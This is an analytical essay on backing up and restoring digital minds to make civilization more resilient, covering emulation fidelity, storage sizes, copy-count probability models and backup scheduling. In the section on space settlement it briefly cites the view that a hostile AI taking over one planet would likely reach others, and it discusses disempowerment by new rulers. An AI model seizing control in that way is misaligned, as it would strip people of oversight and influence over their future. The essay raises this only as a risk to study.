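# Backup and Restoration of Digital Minds as a Source of Civilizational Resilience

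## What a backup of a mind is

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. Nobody has yet shown that one exists, but philosophers and some neuroscientists discuss two kinds. A brain emulation would reproduce the causal workings of one particular brain, not just its outward behaviour. An artificial mind would be engineered, like today's AI systems, rather than copied from anyone's brain, but it might still be a person.

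As with any software, whoever holds the data for a digital mind could copy it, store the copies far apart, and start one if the running version is lost. If people were software, survivors of a war or an earthquake might restart the dead from stored copies, so a catastrophe that wiped out a population would not have to be final. This is the hope behind using backups to make a civilization more resilient. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written at Oxford, applies a similar idea to individuals. It lists "back-up copies" as one reason a person might want the technology, provided that it proves affordable and that worries about personal identity can be answered.

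A mind image is the stored data needed to run a digital mind. It consists of the mind's state at some moment and whatever a computer needs to interpret that state. A backup is a mind image that someone stores without running, so that the mind can start again if its running copy fails. Restoration is starting a mind from its backup, and mass restoration is doing this for a large part of a population after a catastrophe. A custodian is anyone who holds backups for other people. A restored mind remembers nothing that happened after its backup was made. The time between the backup and the destruction of the running copy is called the lost interval, and keeping extra copies of the same backup does not shorten it.

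### Duplicates, mirrors and likenesses

Suppose that a custodian saves a backup of Ada, a digital mind, on Sunday night and also starts a second copy of her on another machine. By Thursday the running copy has had four days of her own experiences, and she may object to being switched off to make room for someone else. She has everything Ada had on Sunday, but nothing Ada has gained since. Unlike the backup, she needs computing power the whole time, and the same disaster can kill both her and Ada if their machines are in the same building.

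A live mirror is a second machine that applies every change in Ada's state as it happens. If the first machine burns down on Thursday, the mirror keeps running and Ada loses almost nothing. But if an attacker rewrites her memories or a fault garbles them, the mirror copies the damage at once, and only Sunday's file still holds her as she was. Operators of ordinary databases keep both mirrors and backups for this reason.

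A person also leaves records, such as letters, recordings or a diary. A language model trained on a diary can learn to write like the diarist, and the likeness may be uncanny. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses this case to distinguish simulation from emulation. The diary model reproduces the statistical patterns of the text. If asked about a childhood memory that the diarist never wrote down, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. The report attributes this to an information bottleneck, since a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. A rough calculation supports this. Writing a thousand words a day for fifty years produces some 18 million words, or about 100 megabytes, while even a minimal description of a human brain's synapses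 takes hundreds of terabytes, several million times as much.

Sandberg and Bostrom state the difference formally. Let a system have a state *x* that changes by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, and let it produce outputs *O* through a function *g*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

A second system, with its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*, simulates the first if, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if *F* also equals *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Engineers could tune the diary model until it produced the right sentences, but its *F* would still be unrelated to the brain's *f*.

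The strict standard, that an emulation must do exactly what the original would have done, is too demanding for any brain. Even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, and two copies of a chaotic system diverge if their starting states differ at all. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's error stays below the brain's own noise. The emulation then does something the original might have done.

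Their roadmap also ranks degrees of success, and two adjacent ranks matter for backups. A "species generic" emulation behaves and learns as human beings do. An "individual" emulation is closer to one particular brain than to any other and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. Only an individual emulation could serve as a person's backup, and whether it would be the same person or a very good successor is a further question. Conversation alone may not distinguish an individual emulation from a good likeness built from text, because the likeness fails only on matters the text left out, and the questioner has to know what those are.

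### What the image has to contain

A backup of an emulated brain needs to record which neurons connect to which, the state of the synapses (the junctions between neurons), and the state of the molecules around them. Electron microscopes supply nearly all detailed wiring maps, but Zanichelli and colleagues point out that their images contain minimal information on transmitters, receptors and ion channels, which determine how strong a connection is and how easily a cell fires. The backup also needs rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. These include the rules of plasticity, by which connections strengthen and weaken. A mind restored without the plasticity rules could not learn.

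A brain also needs something to connect to. Sandberg and Bostrom propose that the software translate between nerve signals and a simulated body, and track bodily states such as exertion or hunger. They distinguish an adequate body, which lets the emulation function and act, from a convincing one, which feels like the original. They warn that newly started emulations may need time and effort to learn to use unfamiliar bodies.

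Researchers have not settled how detailed the description must be. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from high-level modules of thought (level 1) down to quantum interactions (level 11), and assumes that detail below some level doesn't affect behaviour above it. If no such cut-off exists, emulation is impossible. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants settled on levels 4 to 6, though two thought early emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9. John Fiala, who had introduced the scale at the workshop, thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual, and that capturing it fully would probably require level 6 or deeper. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still considered it unresolved which biological details are necessary.

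The list for an artificial mind is shorter, because engineers can read out every part of it exactly. In a system built on a large language model, the weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, store what the system learned. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte. The weights are usually the same for every user. The information particular to one long-running individual is in the text it is working on and the files where it keeps notes between sessions. A backup that left out the notes would restore what the system learned in training but not its history. The system also depends on the program that runs the weights, its standing instructions, the tools it can call, and settings such as how randomly it chooses words.

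### How large it is

People quote two very different data sizes for a human brain because they are measuring different things. One is the size of the raw scan. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Dividing it into cubes (voxels) 20 nanometres on a side gives about 1.5 × 10²⁰ voxels, or roughly 150 exabytes (150 million terabytes) at one byte each. Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, up to nearly twenty times more, because they assume 10-nanometre voxels, which means eight times as many, and their worked example for the fly uses two bytes for each. With their settings, a fly brain takes about 80 terabytes and a mouse brain about an exabyte. They also report compression methods that shrink such data by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce 150 exabytes to about one if the methods worked at that scale.

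A resolution of about 20 nanometres may be fine enough. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a newer technique, which swells the tissue before imaging it, allows dense reconstruction of mouse cortex at that resolution. Participants in the 2007 workshop wanted finer voxels, of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

The other size is that of the model which software extracts from the scan. A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. At four bytes each the lower figure gives 400 terabytes, and at eight bytes the higher one gives 8 petabytes (8,000 terabytes). The roadmap's own estimates start at that upper end and climb steeply with the level of detail:

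| Level in Sandberg and Bostrom | What it adds | Values to store | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | firing and synaptic states | 10¹⁵ connections, 8 bytes each | 8 petabytes |
| 5, electrophysiology | ion channels, voltages, currents | 10¹⁶, 1 byte each | 10 petabytes |
| 6, metabolome | concentrations of metabolites and transmitters | 10¹⁸, 1 byte each | 1 exabyte |
| 7, proteome | protein concentrations, gene expression | 10¹⁹, 1 byte each | 10 exabytes |
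| 10, single molecules | the position and motion of every molecule | 10²⁵, 31 bytes each | 310 yottabytes |

The roadmap describes its numbers of entities as order-of-magnitude guesses. The gap in size between scan and model still looks sound, because it also appears in the mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a running mouse model with simple neurons would need one to two terabytes of memory, compared with an exabyte for the images. A cautious custodian might still want to keep the scan, because if the first extraction missed something important, the images would be the only place to look for it.

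The scan is also needed only once. Mapping at this resolution destroys the tissue and happens after death, but once an emulation is running, saving its state is ordinary file copying, and later backups would require only storage and time.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Complete wiring maps, or connectomes, exist for a few small animals, including about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*. A map of the adult female fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons and took 33 person-years of human proofreading. On 3 September 2026 an international consortium published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, the first in which the brain and nerve cord are joined through an intact neck. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that the map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types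 and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026), from Google Research, a partner in the work, puts the number of synaptic connections at 125 million and describes modelling the human brain as out of reach.

Mapping of mammalian brains is far less advanced. Zanichelli and colleagues report dense reconstructions of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and about the same volume of human cortex. In the human sample, people had fully proofread 104 of some 16,000 cells. A human brain has a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres, and imaging all of it within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel at current speeds.

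A connectome is also only the first item on the list of what a backup contains, and this became a public dispute in 2026. On 8 March, Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) says the company took the female connectome, weighted each connection by its number of synapses, marked connections as excitatory or inhibitory, added a very simple model of how neurons fire, and used the result to control a simulated body. He claimed "91% behavior accuracy" and called the result "a real uploaded animal", but did not explain how the company had measured the accuracy. He acknowledged that the fly could not form long-term memories and that the company could not trace the actual motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body.

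The company's much more modest technical account followed two days later. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes an integration of existing parts. The brain model came from earlier published work. The body walked using controllers that had learned to imitate real flies, and a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, signalled those controllers to turn, speed up or groom. The team set by hand how strongly each signal affected the body. The simulated visual system fed activity into the brain model but had little effect on behaviour. Eon's staff wrote that the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had released code for the brain model but not for the link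 to the body, which was the new part.

The male map set off a second wave in September, when hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". He argues that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the strength of each synapse, the delay of its signal or the electrical properties of each cell. The brain model that Eon used fills these gaps by giving every neuron the same parameters and scaling every connection by a single constant, found by trial and error. Many of the September demonstrations reproduced even less of the fly, because their makers had trained a flexible program on top of the wiring and that program produced the behavior. The maker of the game-playing fly had trained it on one music track, and it could not play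 others.

Mineault has the stronger argument. The Eon model shows that wiring carries a surprising amount of information about feeding and grooming, but all flies share those behaviours, and a backup has to preserve the differences between individuals. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even genetically identical flies keep individual habits for days, such as a bias toward turning left. To learn whether a model had kept the habits of the fly that was scanned, researchers would need records of that fly from when it was alive. Datasets that combine activity and structure from one individual are exceptionally rare, though Januszewski and Jain mention a preliminary one for a single larval zebrafish.

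Copying artificial systems is already routine. AI companies load identical weights onto thousands of machines, and anyone who downloads an openly published model can use a checksum to confirm that every bit matches. Two exact copies may still answer the same question differently because of random sampling and small rounding differences between chips, but their stored data are the same. If one of these systems were a person, copying it would be easier than the other steps of backing it up.

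### The assumption that software can be conscious

The idea that a digital mind could have experiences is an assumption. Sandberg and Bostrom tie it to multiple realizability, the thesis that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials, and note that an emulation could fill a person's social role without having experiences. Holden Karnofsky defends the assumption in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* by imagining that someone replaces his neurons one at a time with electronic parts that take the same inputs and give the same outputs. His behaviour never changes, so he could never remark that his experience was fading, and he concludes that it would not fade. He expects this view to be "fairly common, though not universal" among philosophers of mind. John Searle rejected the assumption in 1980 with his Chinese room argument, which holds that running a program is not enough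 for understanding, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anyone wet. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch reject it on the basis of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of a system, so that an ordinary digital computer would have next to none even if it emulated a brain faithfully. Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. On all these views, Karnofsky cannot infer unchanged experience from unchanged behaviour. If they are right, mass restoration could bring back a population's knowledge, skills and manners without bringing back anyone who could benefit.

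## The argument that copies make a civilization harder to destroy

Suppose that software can be conscious after all. Backups would then make a civilization harder to destroy only if five more claims were true.

| | Premise | Later sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers can copy minds. | Cryonics and brain preservation as existing practice |
| 2 | Copies can fail independently, so that the loss of one makes the loss of the others no more likely. | How often to back up and where to keep the copies; Theft of stored minds |
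| 3 | Custodians replace lost copies faster than accidents destroy them. | Storage that lasts for centuries and formats that can still be run; Proving that a stored mind has not been altered |
| 4 | After a catastrophe, someone or something can restore the dead. | What must survive for restoration to be possible; Who decides on restoration after mass destruction |
| 5 | Restoration gives back what mattered. | Whether the restored mind is the same person; What is lost when a mind that can be restored is destroyed |

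Digital minds may never exist. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasters, gives reasons on both sides. Demand for companions and uploads makes digital minds more likely, as does the prospect of much more computing power. But creating them may prove too difficult, regulators may slow it down, or a catastrophe may come first, in which case there would be no backups to protect the civilization.

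Philosophers disagree about whether restoration gives back what mattered. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose that a person can survive as an emulation much as a patient survives a coma. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* treats both death and remaining the same person as matters of degree for anyone who has a backup. The premises about independence and replacement are easier to make precise because they concern probabilities.

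### How many copies it takes

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculate how many backups someone would need to have a chance of living forever. They assume that each copy has a probability μ of destruction in any year, that the copies fail independently, and that a surviving copy quickly replaces any that is lost. With *N* copies, the chance of losing all of them in one year is μᴺ. If μ is 1%, that is one in ten thousand for two copies and one in a million for three.

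Most of this safety comes from replacing lost copies. If custodians left three copies alone for 300 years, the chance of losing all three would be 86%. If they replaced losses every year, it would be about 0.03%. Checking once a decade instead of once a year makes losing all three almost ninety times as likely, because there is more time for the remaining copies to be lost before the missing ones are replaced.

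To survive forever, the mind has to get through every single year, so its chance *P* of doing so is a product with infinitely many factors:

*P* = (1 − *q*₁) × (1 − *q*₂) × (1 − *q*₃) × …

Here *q*ₜ is the chance of losing every copy in year *t*. If the number of copies never changes, every factor is the same number below one, so the product shrinks toward zero. Three copies, each with a 1% annual chance of loss, have a 37% chance of lasting a million years and a less than one in 20,000 chance of lasting ten million.

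*P* stays above zero only if the yearly risks shrink so fast that their sum is finite. With a constant μ, the number of copies therefore has to keep growing. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) had already shown that one extra copy a year is enough. In its example, data are stored on hard drives that each have an even chance of lasting the year. If the owner starts with one drive, adds another every year and rebuilds any that fail, the data have a 28.9% chance of surviving forever.

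Sandberg and Armstrong proved that much slower growth will do. Let the number of copies in year *t* be the logarithm of *t* to some base *a*, so that the custodian adds one copy each time the collection becomes *a* times as old. The yearly risk is then

*q*ₜ = μ^(logₐ *t*) = 1/*t*ᵇ, where *b* = log(1/μ) ÷ log *a*,

and the sum of 1/*t*ᵇ over all years is finite if *b* is greater than 1. This is so whenever *a* lies between 1 and 1/μ.

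The condition makes sense if the collection's life is divided into stages, each with one more copy than the last. If μ = 1% and *a* = 10, each stage lasts ten times as long as the one before, but the extra copy cuts the risk in each year by a factor of 100, so the stage adds only a tenth as much risk. If *a* were 200, each stage would add twice as much risk as the last, and the collection would eventually perish even though it kept gaining copies.

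The formula gives too few copies in the first ten years, so suppose the custodian keeps two from the start and then rounds up to whole copies. Keeping two copies until year 100 carries a total risk of about 1% of losing every copy. Three copies until year 1,000 add 0.09%, four until year 10,000 add 0.009%, and all later years together add about 0.001%. The chance of surviving forever is therefore about 99%, and the collection has only six copies after a million years.

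Maintaining such a collection takes little copying. Accidents destroy an average of μ*N* copies a year, and the custodian has to replace those and occasionally add a new one. With six copies, that means about one replacement every 17 years. The paper's formula for the copying rate omits the surviving copies, so it gives a long-run requirement of 1/μ, or a hundred new copies for each one lost. Including the survivors reduces this to one.

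Safer storage can take the place of extra copies. If better technology made the yearly risk to each copy fall in inverse proportion to time, two copies would be enough forever.

### When copies share a cause of loss

Real copies seldom fail independently. In one example from Sandberg and Armstrong, a fraction of the copies would all be lost together, perhaps because they are in the same building, while the rest fail independently. The copies in the building protect the mind no better than one copy would, so if three of six copies are there, the six are only as safe as four independent ones. The custodian needs more copies than if all of them failed independently, but the number needed still grows with the logarithm of time.

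The more strongly the copies' failures are correlated, the more copies the collection needs. If it took *N*² real copies to match the safety of *N* independent ones, the collection would need 36 copies after a million years instead of six. If it took 10ᴺ, the collection would need a million.

A common-mode failure is a single cause that destroys or corrupts many copies at once, such as the giant comet in Eubanks's example. If an event has a constant probability ε of wiping out every copy in a given year, the chance of surviving *n* years is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, however many copies there are. The table includes a 0.01% yearly chance of such an event, in addition to each copy's own 1% yearly risk.

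| Copies | Yearly risk of losing all to separate accidents | Total yearly risk | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.01% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.010001% | 90.5% |
| no limit | 0 | 0.01% | 90.5% |

The second copy cuts the total risk about fiftyfold, and the third cuts it in half. Further copies barely reduce it. Because of the shared risk, there is no longer a 99% chance of surviving forever, and the chance of lasting even 10,000 years cannot rise above 37%, however many copies there are. Someone who already has three copies would gain more by halving the shared risk than by making a thousand more copies.

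The shared cause may be the backup system itself. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that the system for noticing and replacing lost copies can fail, and that such a failure affects every copy. They suggest running several independent management systems, with a further system to replace any that fail. This produces a tree of systems that very slowly gains levels. They accept that outside causes and mistakes in the tree's design will still limit how well it protects the copies. A large collection of copies may even add to the danger, because it is a tempting target for terrorists.

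Copies are also vulnerable if they are all the same. *Quantifying Independence Redundancy in Systems* (2023) notes that identical components may run into the same error, so several of them give less protection than their number suggests. Eubanks recommends varying the copies, following the example of life on Earth, which has spread into so many habitats that almost nothing kills all of it.

A custodian can follow this advice only in part. Copies of Ada can be kept on different kinds of hardware, in different file formats and under different management. But they all have to contain the same mind, because a copy with different memories or a different character would be a backup of someone else. If a flaw in Ada's software made her crash on a certain date, every copy would crash on that date. The custodian of a whole population can follow the advice more fully, because its members already differ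 from one another.

### Worldwide catastrophe and deliberate attack

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) applies the same reasoning to institutions run by artificial minds. Error-correcting codes correct small hardware faults. Larger accidents, such as an earthquake that wrecks a data centre, are rare and easy to notice, so the institution can replace the lost copy from another site. If the institution spreads all its information, AI systems and necessary resources across the Earth, only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy it.

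John Smart, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that minds which can be stored and emulated are as safe from existential risks as their whole network of backups, and that the risks become negligible once this network extends beyond the Earth. The first claim is nearly true by definition, but the second assumes that no threat can reach the whole network.

One objection is that backups protect against local accidents, which do not threaten civilization now. About eight billion people are spread across the continents, and no fire or earthquake has come close to killing them all. On this view, global catastrophes and deliberate attacks are the cases that matter, and backups only give a civilization the kind of safety it already has.

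The objection is strongest when the threat is an intelligent enemy. An earthquake in one city doesn't make one on another continent more likely, but an attacker who has destroyed one site will go on to the next. Suppose the attacker has a 90% chance of success at any site. If each site takes a separate attack, the chance of losing them all is 73% with three sites, 35% with ten and only 0.5% with fifty, so copies still help. If all the sites run the same software and one flaw opens them all, the chance is 90% no matter how many there are.

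Bostrom and Shulman explain why someone might want to attack a population of digital minds. An army that massacres a human population also destroys the country's production, but an attacker who hacks digital minds, or replaces them with others, can leave the hardware intact and take over what it produces. Bostrom and Shulman write that in a mostly digital world security breaches "could risk mass murder or alteration". A conqueror who wanted to keep the machines would then have good reason to look for the backups too.

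Digital minds might think and act much faster than people do, which could make this worse. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wars and revolutions could speed up too, so that a person would have to survive an implausible number of upheavals to live a normal lifespan. If a society and its wars ran a hundred times faster, a shared risk of 0.01% a year would become about 1% per calendar year, and the table's 1,000 years would pass in ten.

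Forethought responds to the threat of attack by imagining an institution with uncontested military and economic power, served by loyal AI systems and able to watch everyone else as closely as it needs to. Such an institution could stop anyone from building weapons that reach every site. This is a demanding requirement, and it could entrench whoever holds the power. It may also fail. Forethought's main doubt about preventing worldwide destruction concerns cybersecurity, because a hack might cause worldwide damage under centralized power that it could not cause under a more decentralized system.

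Forethought cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction, or a collapse without recovery, this century. That is a hundredth of the shared risk in the table. The worst natural disasters, asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, would do most of their global damage by filling the sky with dust and killing the plants that people eat. A civilization of machines would not need those plants and could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared. It would also be immune to biological pandemics.

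This weakens the objection, because a global catastrophe for people need not destroy data. Backups are useful to a civilization mainly because they fail in different ways from human bodies. A plague that killed everyone would leave the disks intact, but someone or something would still have to start the restoration, and no people would be left to do it.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a study of space settlement, gives a way to measure this benefit without assuming independent failures. A settlement lowers the chance of losing the whole population by the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the settlement survives *given* that catastrophe. The same calculation applies to a vault of backups, if survival includes being able to restore people. A vault that would survive 90% of plagues but only 10% of cyberwars is worth having if plague is the main danger,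 but it adds little protection if the main danger is cyberwar.

The study also gives a cost example. Suppose a settlement costs more than an alternative that protects the population half the time, and the difference is a thousandth of the value at stake. If the settlement would survive 90% of the time, it is worth the extra money only when the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.25%. If it would survive 60% of the time, the threshold rises to 1%. Custodians should make the same comparison before paying for a vault on the Moon. A settlement that depends on imported controllers, medicines or fuel may not last long after supplies from Earth stop, and a vault that depends on imported spare parts would have the same problem.

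Distance may not protect backups from every threat. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that the risks of war, tyranny and disease are correlated between planets, and that the risk from hostile AI is almost completely correlated, because an AI that takes over one planet will probably reach the others. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, which quotes him, questions the claim about AI, because an AI transmitting itself to another world would need a receiver there as well as a sender. Backups might be protected in the same way, since a vault that accepts no incoming signals would be very hard to hack from far away. But it could not receive new backups by signal either, so the people stored in it would lose a longer interval if they were restored.

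JordanStone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that spreading out can increase the shared risk. If a few technologies could destroy a whole galaxy, every independent group that might build one adds to the chance that somebody does. This is a serious problem for settlements of ambitious people with laboratories. It hardly applies to an unmanned vault, because stored minds cannot build anything while nobody is running them.

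The reply that copies still remove every lesser threat is therefore right, and this benefit is large because most deaths come from lesser threats. A backup would save its owner from house fires and local wars, and could save whole cities and small nations from being wiped out. It would also let people recover from some worldwide disasters that would otherwise be permanent. Backups give much weaker protection against an enemy who wants to destroy them, and on the numbers above, such an enemy soon accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk.

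### Whose survival

Copies protect individuals, populations and civilizations to different degrees. Suppose that each of eight billion digital people has three copies in three data centres, counting the running one, and that each centre has an independent 1% chance of destruction in a year. If no two people shared a centre, about 8,000 people a year would lose all their copies. If everyone used the same three centres, the average would still be 8,000 a year, but it would come from a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing everybody.

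Each person runs the same risk in both cases, so someone who thinks only about their own survival has no reason to prefer either. For the population, one arrangement means a small number of permanent deaths each year and the other means a chance of extinction. An operator could also choose an arrangement in between. If there were a hundred centres and each person had copies in three of them picked at random, at least three centres would fail together about once in thirteen years. If exactly three failed, about 50,000 people would die permanently.

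A civilization could survive the loss of most of its members, but keeping their data safe would not be enough to ensure its survival. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three disasters that people often confuse. In extinction, every member of *Homo sapiens* is dead. In irreversible collapse, people may be alive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people may be alive and even prosperous but have permanently lost all real influence over where their civilization is going. A vault could preserve every mind on Earth through a collapse or a takeover, but the backups would do little good if nobody could build a computer to run them or if the new rulers refused to restore them.

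*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilizations that collapse and recover. Two of its measures are more relevant to backups than survival is. The recovery fraction is how much knowledge, technology and resources come through a collapse, and the recovery delay is how long rebuilding takes. Together they affect how much of the time a civilization is functioning. In a simplified version, a civilization that collapses after every 1,000 functioning years and takes 500 years to rebuild is functioning two-thirds of the time. If rebuilding takes 50 years, that rises to about 95%.

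The paper suggests "recovery kits", stores of the knowledge that people would need to rebuild industry, such as how to make medicines and generate power. A backed-up engineer would be a much better kit than a manual, since she could answer questions and notice mistakes. But survivors would need powerful computers and a good deal of electricity to run her, while they could read a printed manual by daylight. If she mostly helped them rebuild the power grid and the chip factories, her help might come too late to speed up recovery by much.

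Death is still permanent for anyone without a backup, which at present is everyone. People without backups might still benefit from other people's, for instance if restored doctors and engineers reopened hospitals sooner. But under the definition of extinction that Sienicki and Sienicki use, a plague that killed every biological human would be an extinction even if billions of emulations were running again a year later. Backups could also make life more dangerous for people who have none. A leader who expected to be restored after a nuclear war would have less to fear from starting one, and those without backups would die permanently.

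## How often to back up and where to keep the copies

A custodian who keeps copies of a digital mind must decide how old the newest one may get and which sites should hold the rest. Operators of ordinary computer systems have dealt with both questions for decades, and many of their methods would work for stored minds. Their reasoning about lost time applies less well, because a person can't relive a lost week the way a computer can redo lost work.

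### The two measures of recovery

The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines two targets that system owners should set before a disaster. The recovery point objective is the point in time before a disruption to which the owner can restore the data. For example, a bank that backs up its accounts every midnight can lose up to 24 hours of transactions. The recovery time objective is the longest a system can stay down before the harm becomes unacceptable.

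For a digital mind, the recovery point objective limits how much recent memory the person can lose, and the recovery time objective limits how long they lie dormant. Suppose Ada's custodian promises her a recovery point of one day and a recovery time of one month. After a fire, she might lose a day of memories and wake up a month later. She would experience nothing during that month, but her rent would come due and her friends would go on with their lives. The month would be only a delay, provided the backup survived, but she could not recover the lost day.

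NIST also defines a maximum tolerable downtime, which covers the whole outage. The recovery time objective normally has to be shorter, because staff still need to reprocess data once the machines work again. Ada would also need time after she was restored to find out what she had missed.

Faster recovery costs more. NIST contrasts a cheap tape backup, which is slow to restore, with a mirrored system, which can take over almost at once. Ada's mirror would need as much computing power as Ada does, so it would roughly double the cost of running her. A tape backup would add only the cost of storage, but she would stay dormant until somebody found a computer for her.

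### How long to wait between backups

Ada loses a lot of her life in each disaster if she backs up rarely, but she spends her time on copying if she backs up constantly. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) approximates the best compromise for long computer jobs, which save their state at "checkpoints" so that a crash does not send them back to the start.

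Let δ be the time that one backup costs, *M* the average time between failures, and τ the time from one backup to the next. Backups take up a fraction δ/τ of Ada's time. If τ is much shorter than *M*, a failure strikes on average halfway through an interval, as Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, explains, so it destroys τ/2 of her life. The total fraction that she loses is

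δ/τ + τ/(2*M*).

A longer interval makes the backup term smaller and the failure term larger. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, −δ/τ² + 1/(2*M*) = 0, which gives

τ = √(2δ*M*).

Young applied this to an IBM computer whose jobs failed about every 15 hours and took 15 seconds to save. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes.

If a backup takes Ada one hour and she can expect one fatal failure in ten years (87,600 hours), the rule gives √(2 × 1 × 87,600) ≈ 419 hours, or about 17 days. She would then lose about nine days on average in a failure, and about 17 at most. She would spend about 21 hours a year on backups and expect to lose about 21 hours a year to failures, since the two amounts are always equal at the best interval.

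Nobody could know *M* in advance for a new kind of person, but the rule works fairly well even with a bad guess. If the custodian thinks failures are four times rarer than they really are, the interval is twice as long as it should be, but the total time lost to backups and failures rises by only a quarter.

Ada could keep running during much of the copying. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), a short note on large computer systems, counts only the part of the save that holds up the work. That part typically lasts seconds, while the rest runs in the background for several minutes. The software would have to freeze Ada's state for a moment, because a file that recorded half of her before a conversation and half after it would describe a state she was never in. It could then copy the frozen state while she carried on. If the freeze lasted one second,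 the rule would give about seven hours between backups.

Young left out the time it takes to restart after a failure. Daly included it in a fuller calculation and found that it has no effect on the best interval between backups, so the custodian can set a schedule without knowing how long restoration will take. In Daly's simulations, the simple rule worked well for a machine that failed once a day but didn't work at all for one that failed every 15 minutes and needed five minutes for each save.

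Both calculations treat failures as random. Young remarked that in practice failures cluster, because people wrongly think they have fixed the cause. Wars and malware outbreaks cluster too, so a custodian should shorten the interval between backups when danger rises. If Ada's expected time to the next failure fell from ten years to one month, it would be worth taking an hour-long backup every 38 hours.

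### Why the rule may not fit a life

Young wanted to save money and assumed that the cost of using a computer is proportional to the time spent on it. So he treated an hour spent on backups as being as bad as an hour of lost work, and ten lost hours as ten times as bad as one, though a person may disagree with both claims.

When Ada is paused for an hour, she loses an hour in which she might have done something else. An hour in the lost interval is one she lived, and other people may remember spending it with her, but she never will. If she minds losing such an hour *w* times as much as an hour's pause, the best interval between backups becomes √(2δ*M*/*w*). With *w* = 100, it falls from 17 days to 1.7.

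The harm of a loss may also grow faster than its length. Losing one day would hardly disturb most lives, but losing a year could take away a marriage. Suppose that one lost day is as bad as a one-day pause, and that the harm grows with the square of the lost interval, so that losing ten days is a hundred times as bad as losing one. The best interval is then τ = ∛(3δ*M*/2), with times in days, or about six days.

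Evenly spaced backups are best when failures strike at random and every hour of work has the same value, but some days matter more than others. Ada might want a backup the morning after her wedding and none during a dull fortnight. A custodian could easily allow for this by running a regular schedule and adding a backup whenever she asks for one. Choosing *w* for people who have never thought about it is harder, and a custodian who simply adopted the engineers' rule would be setting *w* to one.

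### What a population would have to send

Suppose that Ada's mind image takes up one petabyte and that 1% of it changes each day. The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. Backing up those changes would mean sending 10 terabytes a day, or about 116 megabytes a second, which would nearly fill a one-gigabit connection. A city of a million people like her would send 116 terabytes a second, and eight billion people would send almost an exabyte a second.

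At that speed, sending the full image takes 100 days. A custodian setting up a new site would wait that long for each person's first copy, and so would anyone restoring from a distant copy over the same line. It would often be quicker to run Ada at the site where her backup is, or to carry the disks.

Less frequent backups reduce the traffic. If a synapse changes ten times in a day, a daily backup includes it once, while a live mirror needs all ten changes. But if the storage site receives only the changes, then to rebuild Ada as she was on Thursday, the custodian needs the last full image before then and every set of changes in between, and one damaged set can corrupt every later version. The site should merge the changes into a fresh full image from time to time and check the result.

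### Keeping several generations

Custodians have to keep older backups, or generations, as well as the newest one, because the newest may contain damage that nobody has noticed yet. Suppose a fault begins to garble Ada's memories on 1 March and her friends notice on 20 March. Every backup since the 1st contains the damage, and if each one overwrote the last, no healthy copy of her is left.

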